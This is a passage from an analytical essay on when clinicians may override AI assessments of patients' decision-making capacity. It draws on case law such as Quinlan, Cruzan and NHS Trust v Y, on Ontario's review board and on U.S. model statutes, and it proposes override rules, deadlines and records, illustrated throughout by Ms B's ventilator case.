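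Psychiatrists who examine a patient separately will still share some errors, because they have similar training and the patient may mislead both in the same way. The 64% probability of capacity is therefore optimistic. It is also below the 75% a clinician would need to override an output of incapacity if the hospital treats an unchosen death as three times as bad as unwanted treatment. A third independent examination that reached the same conclusion would raise the probability to about 88%. When the stakes are high, further examinations are better than refusing ever to accept that the patient has capacity, though each one delays the decision and some patients find them humiliating.

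### Ethics committees

Hospital ethics committees owe much of their popularity in the United States to the New Jersey Supreme Court's decision in *In re Quinlan* (1976). Karen Quinlan was in a coma on life support, and her father wanted the authority to stop it. Her doctors were unwilling, and prosecutors argued that stopping it would be a crime.

The court worried that fear of liability would distort doctors' judgment about dying patients. It found a possible remedy in an article by the paediatrician Karen Teel, who described committees of doctors, social workers, lawyers and theologians that some hospitals had already set up. Teel thought many doctors would welcome the chance to share responsibility for such decisions. The judges liked this "diffusion of professional responsibility" and compared it to having several judges hear an appeal.

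The court then set out a procedure for Quinlan's case:

1. Her guardian and family agree that life support should stop.
2. Her doctors conclude that she has no reasonable possibility of returning to a "cognitive, sapient state" and that life support should stop.
3. The doctors consult the hospital's ethics committee.
4. If the committee agrees about her prognosis, the doctors may withdraw life support, and nobody involved is liable in civil or criminal law.

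The committee had to judge whether she might recover, which is closer to a prognostic model's task than to a capacity algorithm's. She was in a coma, so her lack of capacity was not in doubt. The committee's agreement also had an unusual legal effect, since most of the committees Teel described could only advise.

Ethics committees still mainly advise, and they do not normally decide whether a patient has capacity. In Kusterbeck's *Decision-Making Capacity of Psychiatric Patients Is Ethically Complex* (2025), the medical ethicist Lianne Glaus Vighetti explains that a physician makes the clinical assessment. An ethicist can recommend in the notes that the team reassess the patient, for example every day once she is off a ventilator and able to speak. The ethicist can also remind staff, as Ms B's doctors needed reminding, that a patient with capacity may make a choice that troubles them.

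When a clinician disagrees with an algorithm's assessment, an ethics committee can help establish what the disagreement is about. For example, the clinician and the developer's expert panel might agree that a patient understands an operation but has difficulty weighing its risks, and still disagree about whether she can weigh them well enough. The committee can point out that this is partly a question of values, and that the legal test should answer it, not anyone's tolerance of risk. It can also ask whether the clinician would have doubted her capacity if she had accepted the treatment.

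An ethics committee that has heard only the clinician's account can't tell whether the patient understands the decision, and its approval may make a weak assessment look thorough. Sharing responsibility is useful when the committee tests the clinician's reasons, but it becomes harmful if each side assumes that the other has checked the facts.

A committee also oversteps its role if it refers a case to court only because it disagrees with the patient's decision. If nobody doubts her capacity, the court has nothing to decide. One proposal, in *Hospital Ethics Committees*, would have a committee give non-binding advice but refer the case to a court if that advice conflicted with a competent patient's decision. This would stop the committee from overruling patients, but it would force a patient with capacity into litigation because the committee disliked her choice.

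### Software as an ethics adviser

Some researchers would like software to advise on ethical questions too. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the arguments in 44 papers found by September 2022. Twenty were commentaries and only one was based on empirical research, so the review doesn't show how well such software works.

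Of the five tools the papers discussed, only METHAD existed, as a proof of concept. It rates an intervention from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) based on the patient's condition and preferences. The other tools included preference predictors for patients who cannot decide for themselves.

Supporters of software that predicts a patient's wishes argue that relatives often choose treatment the patient would not have wanted and find the decision very stressful. An accurate prediction could help with both problems, and small hospitals with no ethics service could also use the software. Critics reply that reducing a person's wishes to statistical patterns threatens her autonomy, and that preferences may be too unstable to predict. A prediction that contradicts a relative's judgment might add to the stress. Clinicians could lose the skill of thinking through hard cases, and hospitals might build a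 preference for cheaper treatment into the software.

These arguments mostly concern what happens after a finding of incapacity. *Artificial Intelligence algorithms cannot recommend a best interests decision* (Wade, 2023) suggests a more limited role for algorithms, which could help by improving prognosis, but this role also applies mostly after such a finding.

A clinician could discuss the disagreement with a general-purpose language model, but the model would be poorly suited to settling it. Its advice would depend on the clinician's description of the patient, so it would not take into account the patient's best answer if the clinician left that out. If the capacity algorithm were also a language model, the two might make the same mistakes. It would be safer for the clinician to ask the model for questions that nobody has yet put to the patient.

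### What a court needs before treatment stops

A court can settle both who decides and what treatment is lawful. Two leading cases on stopping artificial feeding are relevant here because they deal with uncertainty about a decision that will cause death. Neither is directly about capacity, since the patients clearly could not decide.

Nancy Cruzan, the patient in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), had been in a persistent vegetative state since a car accident in 1983. Her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her through a tube, but the staff refused without a court's approval. The main evidence of her wishes was that, at 25, she had told a housemate she wouldn't want to live unless she could do so "at least halfway normally". A trial judge thought this was enough, but Missouri's highest court disagreed and required clear and convincing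 evidence that she would have wanted the feeding to stop.

The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Constitution allowed Missouri to set this standard. The majority reasoned that a wrong decision to continue treatment might later be corrected but a wrong decision to withdraw it could not, so Missouri could put more of the risk of error on those who wanted to stop. The law does not attach a number to "clear and convincing", but a threshold of 75% would imply that wrongly stopping was three times as bad as wrongly continuing. Medical experts thought Cruzan could live another thirty years, so wrongly continuing might also have done lasting harm.

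The decision did not permit hospitals to demand the same proof of capacity from patients who can speak for themselves. For the purposes of the case, the court assumed that a competent person has a constitutional right to refuse lifesaving food and water. The decision also suggests that a preference predictor's output would be hard to use as evidence in a state with Missouri's rule. If a patient's own remarks to a friend are too unreliable to satisfy that rule, a prediction based on what similar people want seems even weaker.

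*An NHS Trust and others v Y* (2018), an English case decided by the UK Supreme Court, concerned a man in his fifties who had suffered extensive brain damage after a cardiac arrest in June 2017. His doctors, a specialist who gave a second opinion, and his wife and children all agreed that continuing to feed him through a tube was not in his interests. The hospital trust asked the High Court to declare that it did not need a court's approval to stop.

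The High Court agreed, and so did all five Supreme Court justices, although Mr Y had died before they heard the appeal. The justices held that the fundamental question is whether it is lawful to give treatment, not to withdraw it. Treating a patient who cannot decide is lawful only if it is in his best interests. They also saw no good reason to require court approval for stopping tube feeding when doctors could stop other life-sustaining treatment without it.

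A hospital still has to follow the Mental Capacity Act and the professional guidance, as Bevan Brittan's *An NHS Trust and others v Y* (2018) points out. And the justices named three situations in which somebody can and should apply to a court: the decision is finely balanced, medical opinion differs, or someone with an interest in the patient's welfare disagrees. (They may soon consider a related dispute. 39 Essex Chambers, a set of barristers, reported in July 2026 that the Supreme Court had given permission to appeal to both an NHS trust and a patient's family in a case called *Townsend*.)

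An algorithm's output that contradicts the clinician's assessment is probably not a difference of medical opinion, because an algorithm is not a doctor who has examined the patient and can defend a view. If such an output were enough to trigger a court case, a tool that was often wrong could send dozens of patients to court. But if another doctor examines the patient and reaches the same conclusion as the algorithm, there is a difference of medical opinion between two doctors. An output might also persuade a relative to object, and the relative's disagreement would count even if the output was a poor reason for it.

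### Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board

Courts are often slow. After Ms B was found to lack capacity, she waited almost four months for the independent psychiatrist's report, and the court did not rule until the following year. A tribunal in Ontario must act much faster.

If a practitioner finds a patient incapable of deciding about a treatment, the Ontario Act lets the patient ask the Consent and Capacity Board to review the finding. The Board says that one, three or five members hear the case within seven days of the application, unless the parties agree to a later date, and decide within a day of the hearing's end. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Consent and Capacity Board Ontario*, the Board issues written reasons within four business days of a formal request.

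The Board may substitute its own opinion for the practitioner's. If it finds that the patient has capacity, the practitioner may not give the treatment without her consent. The Act presumes capacity, so the practitioner should have to prove that the patient lacks it, and the patient should win if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the patient loses, she normally has to wait six months before requesting another review about the same treatment, unless the Board accepts that circumstances have materially changed.

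Once a practitioner learns that the patient intends to apply to the Board, he must also wait 48 hours before beginning treatment. If she applies in that time, he must wait until the Board decides, and then until any appeal is over, unless a court allows treatment in the meantime. Without an appeal or an agreed delay, the process should take about ten days from her objection. The practitioner does not have to wait in an emergency, but even then he may not give the treatment if he has reasonable grounds to believe that she refused it in advance while she had capacity.

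This would be a good remedy for a patient awaiting an operation whose clinician had wrongly accepted an algorithm's finding of incapacity, or wrongly overridden its finding of capacity. It would help Ms B less, because the rule stops a practitioner from starting a treatment and her ventilator was already running. She would still have had a ruling within days.

The procedure also protects only against wrongful findings of incapacity. A patient can use it to challenge such a finding, but a daughter who thinks her mother was wrongly found capable of refusing dialysis cannot. The mother has no reason to challenge a finding that gives her what she asked for. When a clinician overrides an algorithm to find that a patient has capacity, a second examination before anyone acts may therefore be the only check.

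### The patient's right to object

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model law for American states, gives patients a simpler remedy, the right to object to a finding of incapacity. Section 5 covers this right and notice of the finding. Utah's version took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the Utah Code, a patient can object by telling a responsible health professional, in writing, or by any other act that makes her objection clear.

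As soon as the patient objects, the clinician's finding is no longer enough to rebut the presumption of capacity. Staff must treat her as having capacity unless an exception applies, such as her withdrawing the objection or a court finding that she lacks capacity. Under the Utah Code's *Judicial review of finding of lack of capacity* (2025), the patient, a responsible professional, the institution treating her or someone interested in her welfare can ask a court to review the finding.

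In version 2 of Ms B's case, where the clinician overrides an output of capacity, Ms B could therefore undo the override by saying that she objected. The hospital, not the patient, would then have to go to court. That would have helped the real Ms B. But a delirious man who pulls at his breathing tube may also be making his objection clear, and treating him as capable could kill him. Whether the right is safe here depends heavily on the exceptions and on how quickly a hospital can reach a judge.

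Similarly, under *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2994-C*, a patient's objection to a finding of incapacity or to a surrogate's decision prevails unless a court has found that she lacks capacity or there is another legal basis for overruling her. A provision reproduced on FindLaw has much the same effect for patients who have appointed someone to decide for them.

Delaware's law makes it harder to base a finding of incapacity on software. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Attorney ad litem* (2024) explains that in Delaware, only a professional with relevant training can rebut the presumption of capacity outside court, and only after "a contemporaneous examination". A score calculated from last month's records would not meet that requirement. A 2026 Hawaii Senate bill proposed enacting the model law, so more states may adopt similar rules.

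### An algorithm's output as evidence

If a disagreement reaches a court or tribunal, the judges make their own finding about the patient's capacity. The algorithm's output is at most one piece of evidence, and the judges could reject the reasoning of both the clinician and the algorithm.

There is no known ruling or court guidance from 2025 or 2026 on a capacity assessment produced by AI, though one could exist because many capacity judgments are never published. Lawyers are aware of the question, and the March 2026 issue of 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* includes an item on artificial intelligence and assessments.

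The closest guide is how judges treat experts who have not met the patient. In *Macpherson v Sunderland City Council* (2025), the Court of Protection, which decides capacity cases in England and Wales, gave limited weight to expert evidence based only on papers. Karim and Hurst report in *Presumption of capacity* that the judge, Mrs Justice Theis, also reaffirmed that a person is still presumed to have capacity even if she refuses to be assessed or behaves in a challenging way. An algorithm that reads a patient's records is also assessing the patient on paper. Its assessment should receive no more weight than that of a psychiatrist who did the same, and probably less, because a lawyer can ask the psychiatrist to explain her reasoning.

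A lawyer could question the people who developed and used the software, though not the software itself. The clinician who used the algorithm can explain what she entered and why she accepted or rejected the output. Someone from the developer can explain how the company tested it, and someone from the hospital can describe how it has performed there. According to Steps to Justice's *Go to your hearing*, the patient or her lawyer can question witnesses and submit documents at an Ontario hearing. A doctor whose only answer was that the software had classified the patient as incapable would have difficulty showing that he had formed the opinion Ontario law requires.

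In England, a party who wanted to rely heavily on an algorithm's output would probably need an expert to explain it. Inner Temple Library's *Instructing experts, and how long does the leash have to be* (2026) highlights *Bristol City Council v CC*, in which Mrs Justice Theis set out clear expectations for how parties choose and instruct experts. An expert on machine learning could explain the algorithm's error rates but not say whether the patient understood her treatment, while a psychiatrist might be able to assess her understanding but not explain the error rates.

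The law is unsettled on what a hospital would have to disclose. To test the output fairly, the patient's lawyer would need its inputs, its date, the software version, the probability and cut-off behind any category, and the error rates for patients like her. She would also need every other output about the patient, because a hospital that ran the software several times could otherwise disclose only the result it preferred. If the developer withheld these details as trade secrets, the judge would have good reason to give the output little weight.

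Software has one advantage over a human witness, because an expert can change a fact and run it again if the hospital has kept the same version, whereas a psychiatrist can't forget a fact and repeat the interview. The expert could correct a mistaken diagnosis, or reword the summary without changing its meaning, and see whether the output changes.

The Boston screening test suggests how much weight an output might deserve. The tool flagged 37 of the 134 patients whom clinicians had judged incapable (27.6%) and 7 of the 150 whom they had judged capable (4.7%). Flags were about 5.9 times as common among incapable patients, so a flag multiplies the odds of incapacity by that amount. If 20% of similar patients lack capacity, a flag raises the odds from 0.25 to about 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. In theory, that is enough to meet the balance of probabilities standard.

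But a psychiatrist who is right 80% of the time may then examine the patient and find that she has capacity. If the psychiatrist's errors are unrelated to the tool's, this finding divides the odds of incapacity by four and lowers the probability from 60% to 27%, so one ordinary examination cancels out most of the flag's effect. The 60% was also too high to begin with, because the test left out uncertain patients, and a hearing is likely to be about such a patient.

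Judges would need to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a psychiatrist found incapacity partly because of the algorithm's output, her report and that output are not independent evidence. A report she wrote before seeing the output would be much more useful.

### Where each disagreement should stop

Clinicians should resolve most disagreements with the algorithm at the bedside. If the algorithm relied on faulty information, such as another patient's diagnosis, the clinician can correct it and assess the patient directly. If the patient was sedated during the algorithm's assessment and is now awake, the clinician can assess the patient again. When the disagreement is about a minor treatment that can safely wait, the clinician rarely needs to involve anyone else, because she can come back the next day.

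When the treatment is life-sustaining, a second psychiatrist should normally see the patient before the disagreement goes any further, and this would resolve many cases. If both clinicians examine the patient independently and reach the same conclusion, and neither the patient nor anyone close to her objects, the algorithm's contrary output alone is not a reason to go to court. If the psychiatrist agrees with the algorithm's assessment, the first clinician has a strong reason to reconsider, since in the earlier example the first clinician would be right only 10% of the time.

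An ethics committee is most useful when people agree about what the patient can do but disagree about what that implies. A team might accept that a man understands dialysis and can explain his refusal, yet feel that nobody with his history of depression should be allowed to refuse. The committee can help them distinguish their distress from evidence about his capacity. It can also help when relatives feel that staff have ignored them, or when staff on a ward keep having the same argument about an algorithm, but it should not vote on whether a patient has capacity.

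A case should go to a court, or to a tribunal with the power to decide it, if clinicians who have examined the patient remain divided about a decision that could lead to her death. It should also go there if further assessment doesn't resolve the patient's challenge to a finding of incapacity, or a serious dispute by her family or surrogate over a finding either way. *Y* supports a similar approach for disputes about best interests. Sending every disagreement to court would be unworkable. There were 26 in every hundred assessments in the earlier example, and the New Jersey Supreme Court thought that even routine court approval of decisions like Quinlan's would be "impossibly cumbersome".

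Some cases can't wait for any of these bodies. If a patient will die within the hour and nobody can establish whether she has capacity, the clinician should generally keep her alive while somebody finds out, unless she has already validly refused the treatment. The delay can become indefinite, as it did for Ms B, so the hospital should arrange the next examination or court application when it starts treatment.

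## What rules for overriding must specify

Professional bodies broadly agree that clinicians should be able to override medical AI. They have written much less about when to do so, and their main statements don't seem to address capacity. A hospital that bought a capacity algorithm would have to write most of the override rule itself.

### Where professional guidance stops

The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) presents AI as a way to strengthen doctors' judgment rather than replace it. The association accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, but only if humans remain accountable. In 2021 the World Health Organization asked for assurance that clinicians can override AI systems' decisions.

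The American Medical Association has been slightly more specific. In 2024 it recommended "specified qualified human intervention points" in decisions that AI influences, and a human who can override the output in nearly all cases. According to *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), the association's delegates voted this June to campaign for laws under which doctors would use AI tools "at the direction of the treating physician". In capacity assessments, that could put the wrong person in charge, since a treating doctor may be as distressed by the patient's request as Ms B's doctors were.

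Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss several such documents, including a 2025 consensus guideline that recommends that humans overrule AI predictions "when necessary". They object that this leaves each user to decide when overruling is necessary, so a clinician might overrule a reliable system because she dislikes algorithms. Their example of the danger is a 2015 roller coaster crash at the Alton Towers theme park, which seriously injured five people after staff overruled a computerised safety system. Pozzi and colleagues found little research on patients harmed in a similar way.

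Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues (2026) note in *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* that the American Psychological Association holds clinicians responsible for their decisions but does not tell them what to ask a patient about AI or how to document a decision about it.

### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, proposed a more precise rule for diagnosis. If an AI system's diagnosis contradicts the physician's, another physician must give an opinion. If the two diagnoses match, the physician may proceed. Their argument has five steps:

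1. A physician who rejects a colleague's second opinion has to justify doing so, because the colleague is equally qualified.
2. The two can settle the matter by exchanging reasons, and either may persuade the other.
3. An AI system cannot take part in that exchange. Software can show which data influenced an output, but the physician has to interpret this herself.
4. A physician therefore cannot responsibly adopt the system's contrary diagnosis, and cannot fully explain why she rejects it.
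5. Another physician can give reasons and share responsibility, so another physician should resolve the conflict.

The AI system has been compared to a colleague who gives a contrary diagnosis and dies before explaining it. On this view, the physician should not simply adopt the diagnosis, however good the colleague's record was. Language models weaken the comparison because a doctor can now argue with one. But a Turkish guardianship study found that a model's reasons can sound sensible even when its conclusion is wrong.

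Kempt and Nagel concede that the rule gives up much of AI's speed and does little about shortages of doctors. They would not apply it where no doctor is available. They also worry that physicians will look at the AI's diagnosis first and fit their own to it. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a summary of the paper, they suggest software that only reacts to a diagnosis the physician has already made.

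Jongsma and Sand (2022) criticize the rule in *Agree to disagree*. They argue that agreement between a physician and an AI system needs justifying as well as disagreement, because the two can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence. If so, every case would need another physician, and AI would make diagnosis slower.

The earlier example of a hundred assessments suggests that this objection is overstated. The clinician and the algorithm agreed in 74 cases and were both wrong in 2 of them. If a psychiatrist examined all 74 patients, she would on average catch 1.6 of the 2 errors, but she would also wrongly dispute about 14 of the 72 correct findings. If the hospital followed the majority of the three, those 74 examinations would change no findings. It is therefore reasonable to send only the disagreements to a psychiatrist, provided that the clinician reached her finding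 independently, since a clinician who copied every output would never disagree with the algorithm.

Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion takes time and may add a third view. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient. Waiting for a colleague could be dangerous, and the colleague might want a different treatment. The doctor could instead treat the AI's recommendation as a reason to reconsider, and prescribe a short course of blood thinners.

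That kind of compromise is not available for capacity, because the patient either has the right to decide or does not.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could handle every disagreement between clinicians and AI. This is a good argument against a rule that dictates whose judgment prevails, but a weaker one against a rule that specifies who examines the patient, by when, and what they record.

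### Who may override, and after what

The rule proposed in the rest of this section is new and based on the law, evidence and arguments discussed so far. No professional body has adopted it, and no hospital is known to have tested it. The deadlines in particular are matters of judgment.

A hospital would do best to give the power to override to whichever clinician has examined the patient about the decision in question and is trained in the four abilities. It could instead choose any clinician, the treating doctor, a few trained assessors or a manager. But managers and ethics committees have not seen the evidence, and a short list of approved assessors would leave patients waiting at night and at weekends. A clinician who could not bear to carry out the patient's choice should ask a colleague to make the finding.

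Before overriding the algorithm, the clinician should examine the patient at the bedside and record a finding without having seen the output. The hospital can enforce this by having the software withhold the output until she has entered her finding. A finding made after seeing the output is much weaker evidence because of automation bias, although showing her the output first could save time by directing her questions to likely problems. The clinicians Cooper and colleagues interviewed made saving time a condition of using AI. A screening tool needs an exception, since its purpose is to prompt an assessment. The clinician can know that the tool flagged the patient without seeing the score or the reasons.

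If the algorithm's output contradicts a clinician's finding about a patient's capacity, she may keep her finding or change it to match. The rules should require a written reason for either choice. If only overriding requires one, following the algorithm will always be easier on a busy day.

### Valid and invalid grounds

An override needs both a reason to discount the output and evidence from the patient for the contrary finding. Clinicians could easily confuse the two. If the software has mixed up two patients' records, its output is worthless, but that does not show that either patient has capacity.

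| Ground | Is it valid? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm lacked an important fact, such as the patient's correct explanation of the operation | Yes | The fact may be strong evidence about her abilities |
| The patient is unlike those on whom the developer tested the algorithm | Yes, as a reason to discount the output | The published accuracy may not apply to her |
| Her condition has changed since the algorithm assessed her | Yes | Capacity concerns a particular time |
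| The software malfunctioned or used another patient's data | Yes, as a reason to discount the output | The output is not about this patient |
| The clinician thinks the patient's choice is wrong | No | An unwise choice is not evidence of incapacity |
| The patient has a diagnosis that the algorithm already took into account | No | The clinician is only giving the same fact a different weight |
| The clinician would tolerate more or less risk than the law does | No | The patient's rights would depend on who was on duty |
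| The clinician fears a complaint or a claim | No | This has nothing to do with the patient's abilities |

A clinician's hunch is harder to classify. Pozzi and colleagues value the tacit knowledge that doctors gain from years of looking after patients. They criticise the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, who argue that doctors should generally defer to a superior AI system and that tacit knowledge can at most excuse departing from its advice. In capacity assessments, a hunch seems a good reason to ask more questions but not to override the algorithm. If a psychiatrist senses that a patient doesn't really believe she will die, he can ask her, and her answer will be better evidence than his feeling.

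A hospital should require the clinician to write down the missing fact or the change in the patient's condition. If the hospital turned the table into a checklist instead, she could always tick the closest box.

### The evidence for each direction

A hospital could require stronger proof for overriding a finding of capacity than for overriding a finding of incapacity, or the reverse, depending on which error would do more harm. Requiring the same proof for both is better because it matches the standard English courts apply and does not leave the hospital to decide how much worse death is than unwanted treatment. The clinician would ask whether the patient more likely than not lacks capacity, and would presume capacity if the evidence were evenly balanced.

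The evidence a clinician must provide should still depend on the direction of the override. To find that a patient has capacity despite the output, she should record the patient's own words for each of the four abilities, after asking the important questions in more than one way. To find that a patient lacks capacity despite the output, she should identify the missing ability and, in England, the impairment that explains it; writing that the patient "lacks insight" would not be enough. She should also list what she did to help the patient decide.

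The higher the stakes, the more thoroughly the hospital should assess the patient's capacity. If the patient is refusing a blood test, one careful conversation is enough. If the disagreement is about life-sustaining treatment, a psychiatrist who has seen neither the algorithm's output nor the first clinician's finding should examine the patient as well. Applying Kempt and Nagel's rule to every disagreement would require 26 such examinations per hundred assessments, many of them about treatment that could safely wait until the next day.

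When the algorithm's output matches the clinician's assessment, the hospital should still make every check it would have made without the algorithm. If two psychiatrists normally see every patient who asks to come off a ventilator, the second should still see the patient when the algorithm agrees with the first. Pozzi and colleagues cite research on "false confirmation", in which a clinician is wrong and an AI system reassures them by making the same error.

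### Treatment and deadlines while the disagreement lasts

While clinicians resolve the disagreement, the hospital could follow the algorithm's output, follow the first clinician's finding, or keep the patient alive and postpone everything else that can wait. The last is usually best because it leaves the most options open. But if the patient validly refused life-sustaining treatment in advance, the hospital must respect that refusal.

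Continuing treatment is harder to justify in version 1 of Ms B's case, in which the algorithm classifies her as lacking capacity and the clinician finds that she has it. If the clinician has no doubts left, the algorithm's output alone probably cannot make continued ventilation lawful. The hospital can reasonably ask for a second examination before an irreversible step, but it has to be quick. The examination might not delay the patient's decision being carried out. Ms B had agreed to spend three days saying goodbye to her family and friends, and a psychiatrist could have seen her during that time.

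Deadlines are necessary because a hospital can otherwise claim to be resolving its doubts indefinitely. In 2001, 118 days passed between the two psychiatrists' change of mind and the independent finding that Ms B had capacity. For a patient who is refusing life-sustaining treatment, these limits seem achievable:

- A psychiatrist examines her within 24 hours of the override.
- If the two clinicians disagree, a third examines her within three days of the override.
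- If the clinicians remain divided, or the patient still objects to a finding of incapacity, the hospital applies to a court within seven days.

The hospital should have to apply, because Ms B had to begin her own case from an intensive care bed. A missed deadline should not automatically decide the patient's capacity, because an administrative mistake could then end a life or prolong unwanted treatment. Instead, a named senior manager should have to explain the delay to the patient and apply that day.

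Every finding of incapacity also needs a review date. Review after one day is reasonable if the cause is delirium or sedation, and after a week if the patient's condition is stable.

### What to record

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that institutions need to define who reviews an AI-assisted decision, when, with what information and authority, and how the reviewer documents it. For a capacity algorithm, the record of an override should contain:

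- the treatment decision and the time of each assessment
- the clinician's finding before she saw the output, with the patient's own words
- the output, including any probability and cut-off, the software version and the data it used
- the final finding, and the reason for keeping or changing the first one
- any second opinion, and whether its author had seen the output.

The hospital should keep the same record when the clinician and the algorithm agree. This response to Jongsma and Sand's objection takes less work than a second opinion in every case. It also prevents overrides from being the only documented findings, which would make a clinician who overrides the algorithm look more suspicious than one who follows a wrong output without comment.

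### What the patient should know

Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that patients should know where AI is used in their care and what decisions it can influence. They should also be able to question a recommendation and reach a human who can review it. Yu acknowledges that people with delirium or cognitive impairment may be unable to use these rights alone. Many patients undergoing a capacity assessment will be in this position, so a relative or advocate should be able to use these rights on their behalf.

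Before the assessment, someone should tell the patient that the hospital uses software, what information it reads, and that a clinician will make the finding. Afterwards, the clinician should tell her the output, the finding and any disagreement between them, even if the hospital would prefer not to mention an overridden output for fear of upsetting her. If the output leads to a second examination, she deserves to know why another psychiatrist has come to question her.

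A patient may also refuse to let the software assess her. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, think clinicians should respect such a refusal where this is safe and feasible, but that hospitals need not maintain a complete alternative without AI. They assume the patient has capacity, which is in question here. But the presumption of capacity applies to this decision too, and the proposed rule already has a clinician examine every patient, so the alternative exists. The hospital should honour the refusal and not treat it as a sign of incapacity.

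A patient should be able to object to a finding in any way she can, including by shaking her head. Her objection should lead to an examination by a clinician who has not yet been involved, within the same deadlines. Relatives and surrogates should be able to request an examination too, including when they think the patient has wrongly been found capable, which Ontario's procedure does not allow. They should not be able to block a finding that the new examination confirms.

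### Permission that exists only on paper

A hospital could adopt all of these rules and still leave its clinicians unable to override anything. Abulibdeh et al. (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argue that human oversight of medical AI mostly provides symbolic reassurance, partly because constraints on clinicians keep them from properly questioning outputs. Yu similarly thinks that a clinician must be able to review the decision, intervene, and alter, suspend or reverse its consequences, not just be present.

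Yu draws on a commentary that sets out four conditions for effective oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises them as knowledge, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene. An override of a capacity algorithm could fail if any of these is missing.

| Condition | How an override could be empty |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | The clinician cannot see which facts the algorithm used, so she cannot tell whether the patient's answer is new information |
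| Time to assess the output | She has forty outputs to confirm in a four-hour afternoon, which leaves six minutes for each |
| Authority to challenge it | She needs a manager's approval, or her appraisal depends on how rarely she disagrees |
| Practical ability to intervene | She changes the finding, but the software has already written "lacks capacity" on another page of the record, and the night staff act on that |

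A target for the number of overrides can do almost as much damage as a ban. In the earlier example, a clinician overrode the algorithm in six of a hundred assessments and raised the number of correct findings from 90 to 94. If her manager had allowed her only two overrides, each as likely to be right as the original six, she would have reached about 91, even though the hospital could truthfully report that it allowed overrides.

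The rule should bar hospitals from setting targets for clinicians' agreement with the algorithm or ranking individual clinicians by it. It should protect a clinician from penalties, whether she followed the output or overrode it, if she examined the patient, recorded her reasons and acted in good faith. S. 2997 would protect only overrides, which would give a clinician who was unsure a reason to override. The hospital should still be able to discipline a clinician who invented an examination, and to retrain one whose findings other examiners repeatedly failed to support.

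### When to suspend the algorithm

Someone at the hospital needs to review all the overrides together, because individual clinicians see one patient at a time and may not notice that an algorithm has become less accurate. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes law professor W. Nicholson Price's argument that oversight of medical AI already relies too heavily on clinicians reviewing each recommendation.

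A high override rate is a poor trigger by itself, because the clinicians may be the ones making the mistakes. A more informative measure is the share of disagreements in which an independent psychiatrist supports the clinician against the algorithm. In the earlier example, this share is 10 of 26, or 38%. If the algorithm's accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, the share would rise to 16 of 32, or half.

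But a hospital would need roughly 110 disagreements, or about 350 assessments, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that decline, with a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm. Detection would take longer if psychiatrists saw only the disagreements about life-sustaining treatment. A hospital that waited for statistical proof could therefore use a failing algorithm for years.

The hospital should suspend the algorithm immediately when it produces an output based on another patient's data, for example, or when a patient dies after a clinician followed an output caused by a software fault. After an update, the hospital should suspend the algorithm until someone has retested it. If two or three errors are confirmed in similar patients, such as people who speak through a valve, the hospital should suspend the algorithm for that group while it investigates.

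A hospital should also worry if clinicians never override the algorithm. The hospital can compare the findings they recorded before seeing the algorithm's output with their final ones. If they initially disagreed with the algorithm in a quarter of cases and then changed their findings every time, they are deferring to it, and the hospital should stop showing them its outputs until it has found out why.

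### Ms B under this rule

In both versions of Ms B's case, a clinician would tell her about the software, make sure her speaking valve was working, and examine her when she was rested. The table includes invented details of what happens next.

| Step | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician records a finding | Capacity. Ms B explains that she will almost certainly never breathe unaided, that she will die without the ventilator, and why she prefers this | Incapacity. Ms B says that the ventilator is pumping poison into her, and she is feverish and confused |
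| The clinician sees the output | Incapacity | Capacity |
| She looks for a reason to discount it | The algorithm used an old finding of incapacity and had no record of today's conversation | The algorithm used an interview from before the fever |
| A psychiatrist examines Ms B within 24 hours | He agrees that she has capacity | He agrees that she lacks it, probably because of an infection |
| Treatment in the meantime | Ventilation continues while she says goodbye to her family | Ventilation continues and doctors treat the infection |
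| Result | The decision is hers, and the algorithm's output causes no further delay | Clinicians reassess her every day, and if she recovers and repeats her request, the decision is hers |

The result in version 2 would be different if the clinician gave the same reasons as the hospital trust's barrister gave in court: a long stay in intensive care, signs of ambivalence and no experience of rehabilitation. None of these shows that Ms B lacks one of the four abilities. The clinician would have to test, for example, whether the ambivalence prevented Ms B from reaching a decision or was only the hesitation anyone might feel. If the clinician found nothing more, there would be no ground for an override, and Ms B would keep the right to decide.

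If the psychiatrist in version 1 found that Ms B lacked capacity, the first clinician would have to reconsider, and a third examiner would see Ms B within three days. If the clinicians still disagreed, the hospital would go to court within a week. The main drawback of the extra examinations is that Ms B would remain on the ventilator during that week, possibly against a valid refusal.

In April 2001, the rule would have required Dr E and Dr L to record why they had changed their findings, and another psychiatrist to examine Ms B the next day. The rule would not have helped her after August, when her capacity was no longer the obstacle.
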